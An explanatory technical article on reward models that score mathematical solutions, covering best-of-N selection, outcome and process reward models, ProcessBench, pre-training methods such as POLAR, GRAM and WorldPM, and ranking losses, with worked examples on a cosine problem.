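# Reward models that score mathematical solutions: pre-training, training and the reliability of their rankings

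## What a reward model for mathematical solutions does

A reward model for mathematics is a computer model that takes a problem and a written solution and returns a score, a number that should be higher for better solutions. It is mainly used to choose between solutions. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly by chance. Generating many attempts is easier than picking out a correct one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, set the pattern of using a reward model to make this choice, and many later papers still use its word "verifier" for the reward model.

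### From one problem to one answer

The language model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each complete solution it produces for a given problem is a candidate. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a candidate for the problem of finding the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator, a small open model from Alibaba named Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, since cosine repeats every 360°. It then uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which gets the sign wrong. The rest of the algebra follows from that identity and leads to cos 28° and a final answer of 28. The correct identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives the right answer, 152.

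Suppose that a developer samples eight candidates for this problem. Five contain the same error and end at 28, and three end at 152. (These counts and the scores below are invented.) The reward model scores each candidate given the problem. If the top score, 0.91, belongs to a candidate that ends at 152, the system returns that candidate. This procedure is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates sampled. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. A single bad score can make the system return a wrong answer. If one of the candidates that end at 28 had scored 0.95, the user would have received 28, even if the other seven scores were sensible.

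Only the order of the scores matters for this purpose. The OpenAI verifier's score is a probability that the solution is correct, but a score need not be a probability. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train their reward model on the difference between the scores of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Adding ten to every score for one problem would not affect this training, so it does not make scores comparable across problems. Their reward model is a language model in which two small layers that produce a single number replace the layer that predicts the next token.

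### Scores, answer keys and proof checkers

Researchers can grade eight candidate solutions to a test problem instantly because they have its reference answer, but a user with a new problem has none. A user who had the answer would have little need for the generator. In the definitions of *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), the correctness label serves to grade the experiment, and the selection procedure has no access to it. Developers use reference answers to train the reward model and to measure how often it chooses correctly.

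An answer key checks only the final answer, so a candidate that reaches 152 through two errors that cancel will pass. Matching answers also takes some care, because a rule-based comparison may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*).

Computer proof checking needs no answer key. In a language such as Lean, the problem and the proof are both formal code, and the checker rejects the proof if any inference fails. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that with a proof checker, or a suite of tests for computer code, a problem counts as solved if the generator finds at least one correct candidate, because the system can check them all. But somebody has to state the problem formally first, and the generator has to write its proof in the same language.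 A reward model also needs no answer key and accepts ordinary prose, but it makes mistakes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe learned reward models as scoring a proxy for truth that a wrong answer can still satisfy, and regard domains with a sound automatic check as the exception.

### One score for the solution, or one for each step

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Developers usually train it on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used the outcome model's prediction at the last token as the solution's score. The process model gave a probability of correctness for each step. Because best-of-N selection needs one number per candidate, they multiplied these probabilities to estimate the chance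 that every step was correct.

The cosine candidate has five steps. With invented step scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.85, the product is about 0.11. The low third score corresponds to the step with the false identity. A sound candidate with five steps at 0.97 each would score 0.86 and rank higher. However, multiplying the scores also penalizes longer solutions, so a sound candidate with twenty steps at 0.97 each would score only 0.54.

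Step scores show where the error is, and they can penalize a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Their labels are harder to produce because steps, unlike final answers, aren't checked automatically. Either type of model can return only numbers or first write out its checking in words, in which case it is called a critique-writing reward model.

### Majority vote, coverage and the room between them

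A reward model has to outperform majority voting, which needs almost no extra computation. In a majority vote, the system groups the candidates by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives formulas for this rule and for a weighted version, in which each candidate's vote is weighted by its score. In the cosine example, the plain vote returns the wrong answer, 28, by five votes to three.

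Voting is hard to improve on when most candidates are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on problems with both right and wrong candidates. On grade-school word problems where most candidates were right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the paper's own verifier. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the overall selection error was 24.7% with voting and 3.1% with the same kind of verifier. The verifier's gains come from problems where wrong candidates outnumber right ones.

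Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. For a single problem it is a probability. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3 and N = 8, the chance that all eight candidates fail is 0.7^8, or about 0.058, so coverage is about 94%. A perfect selector would therefore return a correct solution 94% of the time. A random selector would do so 30% of the time, the same as a single attempt. A majority vote can do even worse. If all the wrong candidates share one answer, the correct answer wins outright only about 6% of the time and ties four to four another 14% of the time. The generator is the same in all three cases, so these differences come entirely from how the solution is selected.

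The formula overestimates coverage when people apply it to a whole test set using the average success rate. Bay and Yearick prove that this gives an upper bound when success rates differ between problems. For example, if a generator has p = 0.6 on one problem and never solves another, the average is 0.3. With eight candidates, the formula gives 94%, but true coverage is 50%. Researchers therefore measure coverage from samples. Brown and colleagues draw a large pool for each problem and calculate what share of all possible subsets of size N contains a correct candidate.

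No method that only selects can exceed coverage, because even a perfect selector fails when every candidate is wrong, as Tomihari and Ichikawa state formally. In practice, selection has tended to fall far short of that limit. Brown and colleagues sampled solutions to 128 competition problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method they tried, including voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, found a gap with much smaller pools too. They drew four candidates per problem from small open-weight models, and coverage exceeded the accuracy of the vote by 6, 12 and 18 percentage points on three test sets. Drawing more candidates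 does not close the gap by itself, and past some point it can make the selected answer worse.

### Three uses for a score

Besides choosing an output, developers use scores to filter training data and to reward a generator during training. Yang and colleagues did all three with the reward models behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. To build training data, they sampled many solutions per problem. If a problem had a reference answer, they kept the best solutions that matched it. Otherwise, they used a weighted vote to choose a likely answer and kept the solutions with the highest scores. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes solutions, receives a reward for each and shifts toward those that earned more. Finally, they used the reward model to rank the finished generator's candidate solutions.

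Choosing an output is the main subject here, and it is the simplest of the three uses to study because the generator stays fixed. Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept their generator fixed and judged each reward model by how often its top-ranked candidate was correct. In reinforcement learning, a scoring error can also affect later answers, because the generator can learn to repeat whatever the reward model overrates.

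### ProcessBench

Best-of-N results depend on the generator as well as the reward model. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test directly how well models find errors. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models generated its 3,400 step-by-step solutions to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty.

| Problem set | Level | Solutions | Share of right-answer solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
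| GSM8K | grade school | 400 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 1,000 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 1,000 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 1,000 | 51.8% |

For each solution, the model under test must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Numbering starts at zero, so the correct answer for the cosine candidate is 2. Zheng and colleagues stop at the earliest error because a later step that follows validly from a wrong one is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A process reward model that returns scores instead of verdicts needs a threshold, and its answer is the first step that scores below it.

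The labels come from annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. Three of them checked each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators didn't reach agreement. Those were probably among the hardest, so the test may be somewhat easier than the original set of solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time.

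The overall score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and its accuracy on correct ones, b. This mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low unless both accuracies are high. A model that labels every solution correct scores zero, even though its ordinary average is 50. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an early process reward model, found the first error in 32.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and labeled 91.7% of the correct ones as correct. Its score is 47.9, compared with an ordinary average of 62.

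The last column of the table helps show how far final answers can be trusted as labels. By design, half of the solutions in each set had the right final answer, and on Omni-MATH more than half of those contained a wrong step. The exact shares are specific to the generators used, all from 2024 or earlier, but such errors became more common on harder problems for every generator. ProcessBench does not directly test ranking, because each item contains a single solution rather than several candidates for the same problem.

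### What "pre-trained" can mean

Papers on reward models use "pre-trained" in three senses. Most often it describes the base language model before it learns to score solutions. Lightman and colleagues built their largest reward models from a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict the next token, which they then trained further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Yang and colleagues used over a trillion such tokens. After this stage the model can continue a piece of mathematics, but it doesn't produce scores.

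"Pre-training" can also mean a separate stage in which the model is trained to score plentiful, rough data before it is trained on the labels for its real task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) placed this stage between language-model pre-training and fine-tuning on human judgements, and called it preference-model pre-training. (A preference model is a reward model that learns which of several texts people prefer.) The stage used public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, and it reduced the number of human judgements the model needed afterwards. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) follows a similar order, with 150,000 hand-labelled examples in the last stage, and *WorldPM* (2025) studies the effect of enlarging the scoring stage. These are general reward models, with no special focus on mathematics.

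A practitioner may also call a reward model pre-trained simply because it is finished and ready to download. Yang and colleagues published theirs, and *TrajSelector* (2025) lists several more, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Users don't have to train such a model, but they still need the computing power to run it. With about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), it can be nearly as large as the generator whose work it scores.

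## Pre-training before the model learns to score

The cosine candidate is labelled only "wrong", with no mention of the false identity in its third step or why it is false. A reward model can learn from such labels only if it can already do most of the mathematics. Its builder can prepare it by choosing a suitable base model, adding a separate scoring stage, or both. The evidence for the scoring stage is more direct, but many of the experiments measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the correct one.

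### From the next token to a score

At each token, a language model summarizes the text so far in a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers usually replace the output layer with a much smaller one, as in the Qwen2.5-Math reward model. In the standard form that *WorldPM* describes, the new layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. It does this at the last token, where the hidden state covers the whole solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two such layers in a row for Alibaba's process reward models and took a score at the end of every step.

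Training then adjusts the new layer and usually the whole model beneath it. If the labels come as pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same problem, developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is better is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training reduces the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the true order. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the weights change much more.

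Lightman and colleagues kept the text output. After each step, their process reward model predicts one extra token that labels the step, and the probability of the label "positive" is the step's score. They found that stable training needed low learning rates, meaning small adjustments at each update, because classifying text is very different from continuing it.

A base model may already contain some of what a scorer needs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) left a model for images and text unchanged and trained only a linear layer of a few thousand weights to score a web caption above an altered version of it. Using the hidden state from a middle layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by 5.8 points, perhaps because the last layers specialise in choosing the next token. Mathematical solutions are very different from captions, so the figure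 may not apply to them. In mathematics, a design called HSRM also does without a large pre-trained reward model.

### Mathematics in the base model

In 2023, OpenAI gave its models extra pre-training on a collection of mathematical text that Lightman and colleagues called MathMix. It held roughly 275 million tokens of problems with solutions, 880 million of free-form discussion, 130 million of synthetic text and 500 million from the grading of critiques. These parts add up to about 1.8 billion, more than the stated total of 1.5 billion. The large models went through the collection twice, while the small ones went six times through a version without the critique data. Grading critiques is close to a reward model's later job, so the large models may have had some practice at judging before they trained on any step labels.

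The OpenAI team reports that this pre-training improves mathematical reasoning. The controlled experiments don't show how much it adds to ranking, because they vary the labels and keep the base model the same.

Pre-training on mathematics from the web can also make test results unreliable, because problems from the MATH test set circulate online. If the base model had memorised their answers, the reward model could score solutions by comparing them with those answers. Lightman and colleagues removed MATH problems from the pre-training data by matching strings of text, which can miss a reworded copy. They also tested on exam questions published after they had compiled the data, and their process reward model still did better than the outcome reward model and the majority vote.

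By 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team could build their process reward models on Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had already been through both the trillion-token mathematical pre-training and further training on how to answer problems. Their first versions still did not beat a majority vote. Averaged over seven test sets with eight candidates per problem, the reward models chose correctly 64.4% to 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the vote. The candidates came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the same model the reward models were built on. Its ability to solve most of the problems did not automatically make it a good base for judging its own solutions.

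Measuring what the base model contributes requires keeping the labels fixed and changing only the base model. Two papers do this with base models of different sizes. Both use RM-Bench, whose mathematical part pairs a correct with an incorrect solution to a MATH problem and measures how often the reward model scores the correct one higher. Random guessing gives 50%. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models on the same million or so labelled comparisons. With a scoring layer, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 70.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 78.3%. When the models instead named the better solution in text, they reached 72.1% and 81.1%.

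*WorldPM* compares a wider range of sizes, with less regular results. A larger base sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes not at all, depending on the labels and the test. On PPE-MATH, another test made of correct and incorrect solutions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base reached 71.0% after training on about 7,000 labels, and a base ten times larger reached 69.9% with the same labels. With 800,000 labels, the small base reached 79.0% and the large one 79.4%. On RM-Bench, however, the same 800,000 labels brought the small base to 76.6% and the large one to 87.8%.

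Neither comparison isolates the effect of mathematical text, since a larger model tends to be better at everything. Isolating it would require training two base models of the same size on identical labels, with only one having been pre-trained on mathematical text. The case for this pre-training is therefore indirect. A model plausibly must be able to follow a derivation in order to check it, and the groups with the best-known reward models have acted on that assumption.

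A reward model also inherits habits from its base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, even after separating models by training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma start with different biases towards words about personal agency and words about community. More preference data reduces the difference, but a substantial influence can remain even with very large amounts. Neither result concerns mathematics. If all N candidates come from one generator, a bias towards that generator's style should affect them all about equally and do little harm to the ranking. It could matter more if the candidates come from several generators.

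### Practice at comparing, from 2021 onward

According to *WorldPM*, Anthropic's 2021 paper on preference-model pre-training found that the benefit of pre-training carried over to different fine-tuning sets, and that simple better-or-worse pairs worked better than longer rankings. But the team had only about 5,000 human comparisons for fine-tuning, and tested on data of the same kind.

Some later groups replaced the human votes in the pre-training data with text written by models, while Alibaba kept the votes and collected far more of them.

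### POLAR

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, describes POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), the most elaborate attempt to do without votes. POLAR's reward model first learns to tell whether the same language model wrote two texts.

To make one training example, the researchers cut an opening of up to 1,024 tokens from an ordinary text. They then pick two models at random from a pool of 131 base models, which includes 78 intermediate versions of a single one. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B₁. (A small share of the examples uses instructions and a pool of 53 chat models instead.) The reward model takes the opening p and two continuations at a time. The loss is

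−log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with A₁ as a reference. The text from the same source as A₁ should score higher.

The justification comes from reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty there, of strength β, that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. Under that penalty, the reward for a text τ in answer to a prompt x and the ideal trained model π* determine each other:

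r(x, τ) = β log [ π*(τ | x) / π_init(τ | x) ] + a constant for that prompt.

Here π_init is the starting model, and each term in the fraction is the probability that a model writes τ. A reward is thus equivalent to a comparison between two sources of text. The POLAR team concludes that a model able to tell sources apart has learned something general about rewards. This argument motivates the method but doesn't prove the conclusion, since the training task doesn't involve judging which source is better.

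In mathematics, the pre-training loss can favour a wrong solution because it matches the reference. This happens if Qwen2-7B-Instruct writes A₁ and A₂ for the cosine problem and both end at the wrong answer, 28, while a second model writes B₁ and ends at 152.

The second stage is meant to correct this. In each of the 150,000 hand-labelled examples, people ranked three answers to a prompt from best to worst. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns, using the same loss, to score the second-best above the worst. The smaller POLAR model chose the preferred answer in 66.7% of comparisons on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) before this stage and in 79.8% after it. Nearly all the computing goes into the first stage. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pre-training on 3.6 trillion tokens took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, while fine-tuning took 16 GPUs half an hour.

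The pre-training loss falls predictably as the model grows. The researchers fitted the formula L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) to five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, where L is the loss on held-out data and N is the number of parameters. By this formula, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 9%. A similar fit for computation, with an exponent of −0.0342, gives a reduction of about 8% for ten times as much computation. But this loss measures skill at telling models apart, and on the STEM comparisons the 7-billion-parameter model scored only about one point higher than the 1.8-billion one.

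### What produced POLAR's gain

POLAR's main result is an accuracy of 81.0% on STEM comparisons, against 54.8% for conventional reward models. In this test, each model receives a question and must score the second-ranked answer above the third-ranked one. POLAR also receives the top-ranked answer as a reference. The researchers trained further models on the same human rankings, with and without each component.

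| Training on the same human rankings | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR pre-training, with reference | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| No POLAR pre-training, with reference | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| No POLAR pre-training, no reference | 59.5% | 54.8% |

For the larger model, the reference accounts for 22.6 of the 26.2 points and the pre-training for 3.6. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a set of 84 comparisons. If that is the set's size, 3.6 points would be three comparisons. Averaged over all twelve types of task, the larger model did slightly better without the pre-training (76.5% against 76.3%). Scoring answers only by their similarity to the reference, using an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model, gives 72.9% on STEM.

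The POLAR team regards reinforcement learning as the better test, and pre-training has a larger effect there. A generator trained with the full 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.2 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 when the reward model had no POLAR pre-training. On the two mathematical benchmarks, the generator averaged 85.2 with the pre-trained reward model and 83.8 with the other, up from 83.1 before reinforcement learning. References are easy to get for reinforcement learning because a stronger model can write them in advance.

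A user with an unsolved problem has no reference to supply. The builder could use one of the candidates instead, but the score would then measure agreement with that candidate, which may be wrong. Even when the reference is correct, a correct answer can score low because it is written differently. In an example from the paper, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer, three. An exact copy scores 0.69, a correct answer that first lists the letters scores −6.48, and a plain wrong answer scores −9.52. The order is right, but the change in wording and method lowers the correct answer's score by 7.17, leaving it only 3.04 above the wrong one. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can differ far more than these two correct answers do.

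The researchers mention early signs that a reference from a different problem with similar reasoning can also work. If that proves true, POLAR could help choose among solutions to new problems. Wang, Mu and colleagues left POLAR out of their comparison because their tests supply no references.

The STEM labels are also a poor guide to mathematical correctness. Most of the questions in POLAR's main test come from RMB, a benchmark for which GPT-4 did most of the labelling and people checked its labels. The labels record which answer the annotators ranked higher, so a clear solution with a wrong result can beat a terse correct one.

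### GRAM and GRAM-R²

GRAM (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler first stage that does not need a known good answer. The model receives a prompt and learns to write two different responses to it, one after the other, with no label indicating which is better. In the second stage, it receives the prompt with both responses and learns to output "A" or "B" for the better one. To score a single candidate, GRAM compares it with another response in both orders and averages the two probabilities.

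The second stage also uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct letter at 90% instead of 100%. If d is the model's internal score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one, the loss becomes −log σ(d) + 0.1d. This loss is lowest at d ≈ 2.2, so training stops favoring larger gaps beyond that point.

On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same labels scored 72.4% without label smoothing or the first stage, 72.6% with label smoothing alone, and 78.3% with both. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.1%, 72.0% and 80.2% in the same three conditions. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the first stage, which trained the models to write responses.

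Pre-training helps more when the text matches the subject being scored, at least for summaries. Every model in this experiment received the same 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% with no pre-training stage, 67.4% after pre-training on unrelated text, and 74.7% after pre-training on summaries. The experiment did not cover mathematics, but pre-training on unlabelled mathematical solutions could plausibly help in the same way.

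Later results make GRAM look less dependable. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the mathematical pairs of RM-Bench, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored 53.9% and 55.2%, barely better than guessing. On the mathematical part of JudgeBench, another set of paired answers, they scored 80.4% and 89.3%. RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of its solutions, which may explain the lower scores.

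The successor, GRAM-R², learns to write a reason before it gives its verdict. Wang and colleagues first used 40,500 comparisons with human explanations to train a helper model, which writes a justification when given a pair and the correct verdict. The helper wrote justifications for a million labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained GRAM-R² on the results. GRAM-R² then went through three rounds of self-training. In each, it judged new, unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange. The researchers kept the half-million verdicts in which it was most confident, although this filter cannot remove errors that the model makes confidently. The helper then wrote reasons for the verdicts they kept.

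The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 89.8% on RM-Bench mathematics, compared with 81.1% for a model that trained on the same labelled comparisons and gave only a verdict. Both scored 87.5% on JudgeBench mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 72.1% to 88.8% on RM-Bench mathematics and from 77.4% to 81.6% on JudgeBench mathematics.

These gains combine the effects of extra unlabelled data and of writing reasons. A variant that trained on the unlabelled pairs but wrote no reasons helps to separate the two. On the whole of RM-Bench, which includes chat, code and safety, it scored 80.4%, against 79.2% for the model without unlabelled data and 85.7% for the full GRAM-R². Most of the improvement therefore depends on the written reasons.

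### WorldPM and the test on right and wrong answers

WorldPM comes closest to testing whether pre-training on comparisons helps a reward model tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Alibaba's team took pairs of answers to the same question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as better. They collected about 15 million such pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models on them with the Bradley–Terry loss.

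The team first tracked the models' performance on other tests as the number of pairs grew. Six of these tests had definite answers, including one in mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

The models learned the easiest patterns first. Early in training, WorldPM picked the more popular answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, and 57% of the time when it was the shorter. The second figure rose slowly with further training. A short scoring stage could therefore teach a model little more than to prefer longer answers.

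Matching the subject mattered less here than in the GRAM experiment. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from only the mathematics board of Stack Exchange averaged 62.0% over five PPE tests with checkable answers, and one trained on the same number of pairs from all of Stack Exchange averaged 62.1%.

The decisive comparison is between two versions of each model, one with the voting stage and one without, both fine-tuned on identical labels. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

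| Labels for fine-tuning | 7B, PPE-MATH | 7B, RM-Bench | 72B, PPE-MATH | 72B, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | +0.6 | +5.3 | +7.2 | +4.9 |
| about 100,000 | +2.6 | +3.6 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| about 800,000 | +1.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | −1.6 |

Eleven of the twelve changes are gains, and the average is 3.4 points. This is evidence that votes on forum answers can help a reward model recognise correct mathematics, but the reason for the gains is unclear. The versions without the voting stage are plain Qwen2.5 models, so part of the gain may come from training on millions more technical answers, regardless of their votes.

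There is still little evidence that this pre-training helps a reward model choose among many candidate solutions. Picking the better of two solutions is easier than finding one correct solution among a hundred, and a gain of a few points on the first task can't be used to predict the gain on the second. The base models were general ones, without the mathematical specialisation that Zhang and colleagues started from, and they were fine-tuned on general preference labels. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the benefit also shrank on both tests as the number of labels grew, and by 800,000 labels pre-training had lowered its RM-Bench score. In mathematics, answer keys can supply that many labels at little expense.

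## Training the model on final answers

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can label solutions to it without anyone reading them. The generator writes several solutions, and a short program compares each final answer with the answer key and labels the solution right if they match. The eight cosine candidates give three examples labelled right and five labelled wrong. Generating and labelling another hundred would take only more computing.

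### The OpenAI procedure of 2021

Cobbe and colleagues first needed problems with reliable answers. They hired people to write about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve, and published them as GSM8K. Other workers solved a subset again and still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so a few reference answers are probably wrong or ambiguous.

The OpenAI team set aside about 1,000 problems for testing and used the rest to train a reward model based on GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time:

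1. Fine-tune the generator on the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions for two epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the data.)
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. Train the reward model on these solutions for one epoch.

In a longer run of 100 epochs, the 6-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on a single attempt rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. A model trained repeatedly on the same solutions becomes overconfident, and its attempts become less varied. The reward model then has fewer kinds of mistake to learn from, and the attempts it ranks in the final selection are less likely to include a correct one.

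### Scoring every token

The reward model starts as a copy of the generator. One special token in its vocabulary is used only for scoring, and two new parameters shift and scale the model's output for that token. Starting from the generator worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the model to score the solution after every token. The target at every token is 1 if the solution ends at the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is hard to predict early in a solution, and the model learned more slowly than one that gave a single score at the end. But it eventually performed better, and it was still improving late in training, when the other model had begun to overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples more closely but did worse on new ones.

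The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model that scores only the end of a solution can memorize answers. Each training problem has 100 solutions but one correct answer, so the model can learn that answer and check the last line for it, which doesn't help on new problems. Training the model to score the earlier tokens too encourages it to judge the reasoning. An experiment with dropout, which makes memorizing harder by switching off a random part of the network at each training step, fits this explanation. With 20% dropout, the model that scored only at the end did about as well as the one that scored every token. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI suggested that memorizing may also explain why reward models didn't help when there were few training problems.

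Cobbe and colleagues also kept training the reward model to predict the next token of solutions, and added this loss to the loss for predicting correctness. They repeated the human-written solutions 100 times so that this text made up half of the training data. The combined training gave better results than training on correctness alone, probably because learning how solutions are usually written helps the model distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones.

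In another experiment, the team varied the sizes of the generator and the reward model separately. A large generator with a small reward model did much better than the reverse. The team inferred that the reward model may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the work thoroughly. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a better generator raises the accuracy of any selection method, including a random choice.

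### The gain in 2021 and what followed

The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter generator solved about 21% of the test problems in a single attempt. With 100 candidates and a reward model of the same size, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned generator with 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues therefore described the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. That comparison leaves out the computation needed for each answer. Writing and scoring 100 candidates takes about 200 passes through the small model, or around seven times the computation of one attempt by the large one. Accuracy also declined when the team used more than 400 candidates.

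OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on problems from the set, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that reaching 80% by fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84.8% in one attempt. It had trained on far more mathematics, and a reward model had helped to select its training solutions.

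### Ranking right candidates above wrong ones

The 2021 reward model learned to score each solution separately. It could reduce its loss partly by recognizing which problems the generator usually solves, but that doesn't help it choose among candidate solutions to one problem. Later developers often trained reward models on comparisons between solutions to the same problem instead.

To train Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, Yang and colleagues sampled six candidate solutions for each of 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, about 3.7 million in all. They labelled each candidate by whether its final answer was correct, and dropped every problem whose candidates were all right or all wrong, since there was no right solution to compare with a wrong one. To keep this filter from leaving only very simple problems, they added candidates from models of other sizes and from intermediate versions, which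 also helped to balance right and wrong solutions.

For a problem x with k right candidates and 6 − k wrong ones, the loss is

L = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] · Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here r is the score, and the sum covers every pair of a right candidate y⁺ and a wrong candidate y⁻. Each term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the Bradley–Terry model treats human preferences as noisy signs of an item's underlying strength. With an answer key there is no human preference to model, so the formula only penalizes the reward model for ranking a pair in the wrong order or giving the two candidates scores that are too close.

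Suppose that two of six candidates for the cosine problem end at 152 and four end at 28. The reward model gives the right ones 2.0 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 and −2.0. (These scores are invented.) The loss has eight terms:

| | Wrong, 1.0 | Wrong, 0.0 | Wrong, −1.0 | Wrong, −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Right, 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

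The average loss is 0.28. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the right candidate scoring 0.5 and the wrong one 1.0. This pair accounts for over 40% of the total loss, so training will mostly push the right candidate's score above the wrong one's. No term in the loss compares the two right candidates with each other, so the model can score them equally.

This loss measures the whole ranking, while best-of-N selection depends only on the top candidate. If the second right candidate's score dropped from 0.5 to −3.0, the loss would rise to 1.38, but the system would still return a right answer. If instead the best wrong candidate's score rose from 1.0 to 2.5, the loss would be only 0.51, but the system would return a wrong answer.

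Handling the candidates as a group takes less computing because the model scores each of the six once, whereas processing the eight pairs separately would take sixteen scorings. *AceMath* (2024), a report on another family of mathematical models, uses the same loss and compares it with alternatives. Training pair by pair gave similar accuracy but took 3.7 times as long. Judging each candidate separately as right or wrong lowered the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter reward model from 69.5% to 68.7%.

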